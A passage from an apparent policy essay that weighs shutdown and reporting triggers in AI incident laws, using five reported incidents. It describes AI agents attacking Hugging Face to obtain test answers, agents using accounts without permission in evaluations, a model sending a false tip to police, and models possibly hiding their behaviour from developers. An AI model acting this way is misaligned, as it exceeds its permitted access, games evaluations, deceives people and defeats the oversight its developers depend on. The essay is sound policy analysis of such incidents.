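One view is that a trigger is too high if the Hugging Face attack would not meet it. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for the world and accepted that its agents had taken dangerous actions that no human directed. On this view, the damage was low mostly by luck. The agents were trying to get the answers to a test, and agents with the same access and a more destructive aim could have done far more harm. An emergency power that is unavailable until such an attack happens would be of little use.

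The opposite view is that governments should save shutdowns for worse events and handle incidents like these through reporting. The attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week by the time OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI then deactivated the research model, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it, so a shutdown order would mostly have required what the company was already doing. A power that applied to all five incidents would also give officials wide discretion over which company to punish. Anthropic's June policy framework similarly asks for safeguards against overbroad government discretion. Reporting avoids much of this problem. Wei and Heim treat near misses, mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels as separate choices, so a reporting system can collect small events without treating them as emergencies.

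The second view seems right about shutting down a public service. Nothing in the five incidents would have justified cutting off the hospitals and firms that used GPT-5.6 Sol, since the attack on Hugging Face did not come from the commercial service. The view is much less convincing about an internal evaluation, which has no customers. Suppose pausing one for a week costs $1 million and would fully prevent a possible $50 million loss. The pause is worthwhile if the chance of that loss is above 2 per cent. If shutting down the public service cost $50 million, it would not be worthwhile even if the loss were certain.

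This suggests a lower trigger for internal tests and training than for services that people depend on. For example, an agent's unauthorised access to another organisation's systems could be enough to trigger a short pause of the evaluation in which it happened. None of the proposals makes this distinction in its trigger. The Kill Switch Act comes closest to the reverse, because it is weakest where an order would affect the public least.

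SB 53's failure to require a report is the hardest outcome to defend. A report would have taken OpenAI a few hours and interrupted nobody's service, and the state's emergency office would have had a legal right to the facts instead of relying on what the company chose to publish.

### Incidents that nobody disclosed

These five cases are a biased sample. Most of what is known about the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents comes from the developers, and OpenAI set the terms of the outside review. A company that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than one that does not, and may look worse as a result. Incidents are also more likely to become public when a victim notices them. If a model hid its behaviour from its developer and harmed nobody else, the incident would not appear in any list.

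The incidents developers find depend on how hard they look. While reviewing the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found a few accounts that its models had used without permission in other evaluations. It might never have looked for them without the attack. The false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July became known only in the autumn, and similar cases from October to December may not become known until well into 2027.

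The sample also contains only events that somebody considered worth publishing, so it can show which triggers miss serious incidents but not how often they would fire on trivial ones. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover all five incidents here, but so would a rule that required a report every time a model did anything unexpected. Judging the reporting burden fairly would require a large number of ordinary agent logs, including the harmless oddities.

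New reporting laws would give officials a better sample of incidents, but outside researchers may not get to see it. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records laws, and the state will publish only an anonymised annual summary, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. The FRONTIER Act would require a similar summary, first due by January 2028. The AI Incident Reporting Act would also keep reports from the public, but Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders within 48 hours about any that involved an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm. Publishing basic facts about each incident, such as the setting, the type of conduct and the estimated loss, would let outside researchers check whether the thresholds are set at the right level without revealing how anyone got past a safeguard.
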